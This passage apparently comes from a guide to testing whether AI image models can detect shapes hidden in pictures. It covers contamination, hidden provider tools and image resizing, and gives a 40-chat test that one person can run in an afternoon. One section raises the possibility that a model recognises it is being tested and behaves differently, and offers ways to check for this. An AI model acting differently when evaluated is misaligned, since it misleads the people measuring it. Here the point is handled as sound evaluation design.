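Computer-generated scenes could be harder or easier than the pictures people share, and a model might do well on one generator's style and badly on another's. The tester can use more than one generator and add some real pictures. Private photographs are useful because models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Nearly 30% of the pictures Kołos and colleagues used came from the question writers' private collections.

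Once a tester publishes new pictures, they are no longer new to later models. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes one solution, a programme that tests models on image data kept in a secure environment. Outsiders can't inspect the pictures, so they have to trust the organisation that holds them. A smaller tester could publish half of the pictures and keep the rest private to test later models.

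#### The provider may interfere

A chat app may remember earlier conversations, switch to another model or use image tools without showing them. Any of these could make trials depend on each other or give the model help that the tester doesn't know about. An API usually gives the tester more control, but it may still resize images, and shrinking a hidden-content image can reveal what it hides.

The tester should turn off memory and tools where possible and record the date, model version and image size. If tools can't be turned off, the score measures the model and its tools together. Running the basic condition twice can reveal some changes during the test, but it won't detect a tool that runs every time.

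#### The model may recognise a test

Signs of a test may lead a model to examine images more carefully than in ordinary use, or to report hidden objects more readily. Those signs don't reveal which of 100 objects is in a new picture, so they can't explain a high score on the open question. If the model did report hidden objects more readily, it would also produce false alarms on the empty scenes.

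It is harder to rule out that the model is looking more carefully than usual. If so, the score would show what it can do when it looks carefully, but not how often it would notice a hidden word in someone's holiday photograph. The tester could estimate that by mixing the illusion images with ordinary ones and asking for a plain description of each.

### A version for one afternoon

Someone with a few hours can still run a useful test with 20 of their own photographs and five simple shapes, such as a star, a heart, an arrow, a cross and a crescent. The tester randomly assigns each shape to four photographs, then uses an image editor to add it to them as a large, soft-edged patch slightly lighter than its surroundings. A friend checks that the shape is visible from across the room.

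Each photograph then goes into a new chat, with memory off and the same prompt: "One of these shapes is hidden in this picture: star, heart, arrow, cross or crescent. Which is it?" Only the first answer counts. Guessing would get about four right, so nine or more is good evidence that the model is using the pictures.

The tester then repeats the test with the unedited photographs, still in new chats, and counts how often the answer matches the shape in the edited version. This should happen about four times. A much higher number would mean that the photographs themselves suggest the answers. For example, a photograph of a church might suggest a cross.

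The whole test takes 40 chats. It rules out luck, feedback and memory of famous pictures reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether the model would notice a shape without being told one is there.

A score below nine is harder to interpret. A model that saw half of the shapes and guessed the rest would reach nine 94% of the time, but one that saw only a fifth of them would reach it 27% of the time. A low score makes a strong ability unlikely without ruling out a weak one. If the score is seven or eight, the remaining time is better spent making 20 more pictures than asking about the same ones again. The tester should then judge the new set by itself, since adding pictures until the total looks convincing would make a lucky pass more likely.
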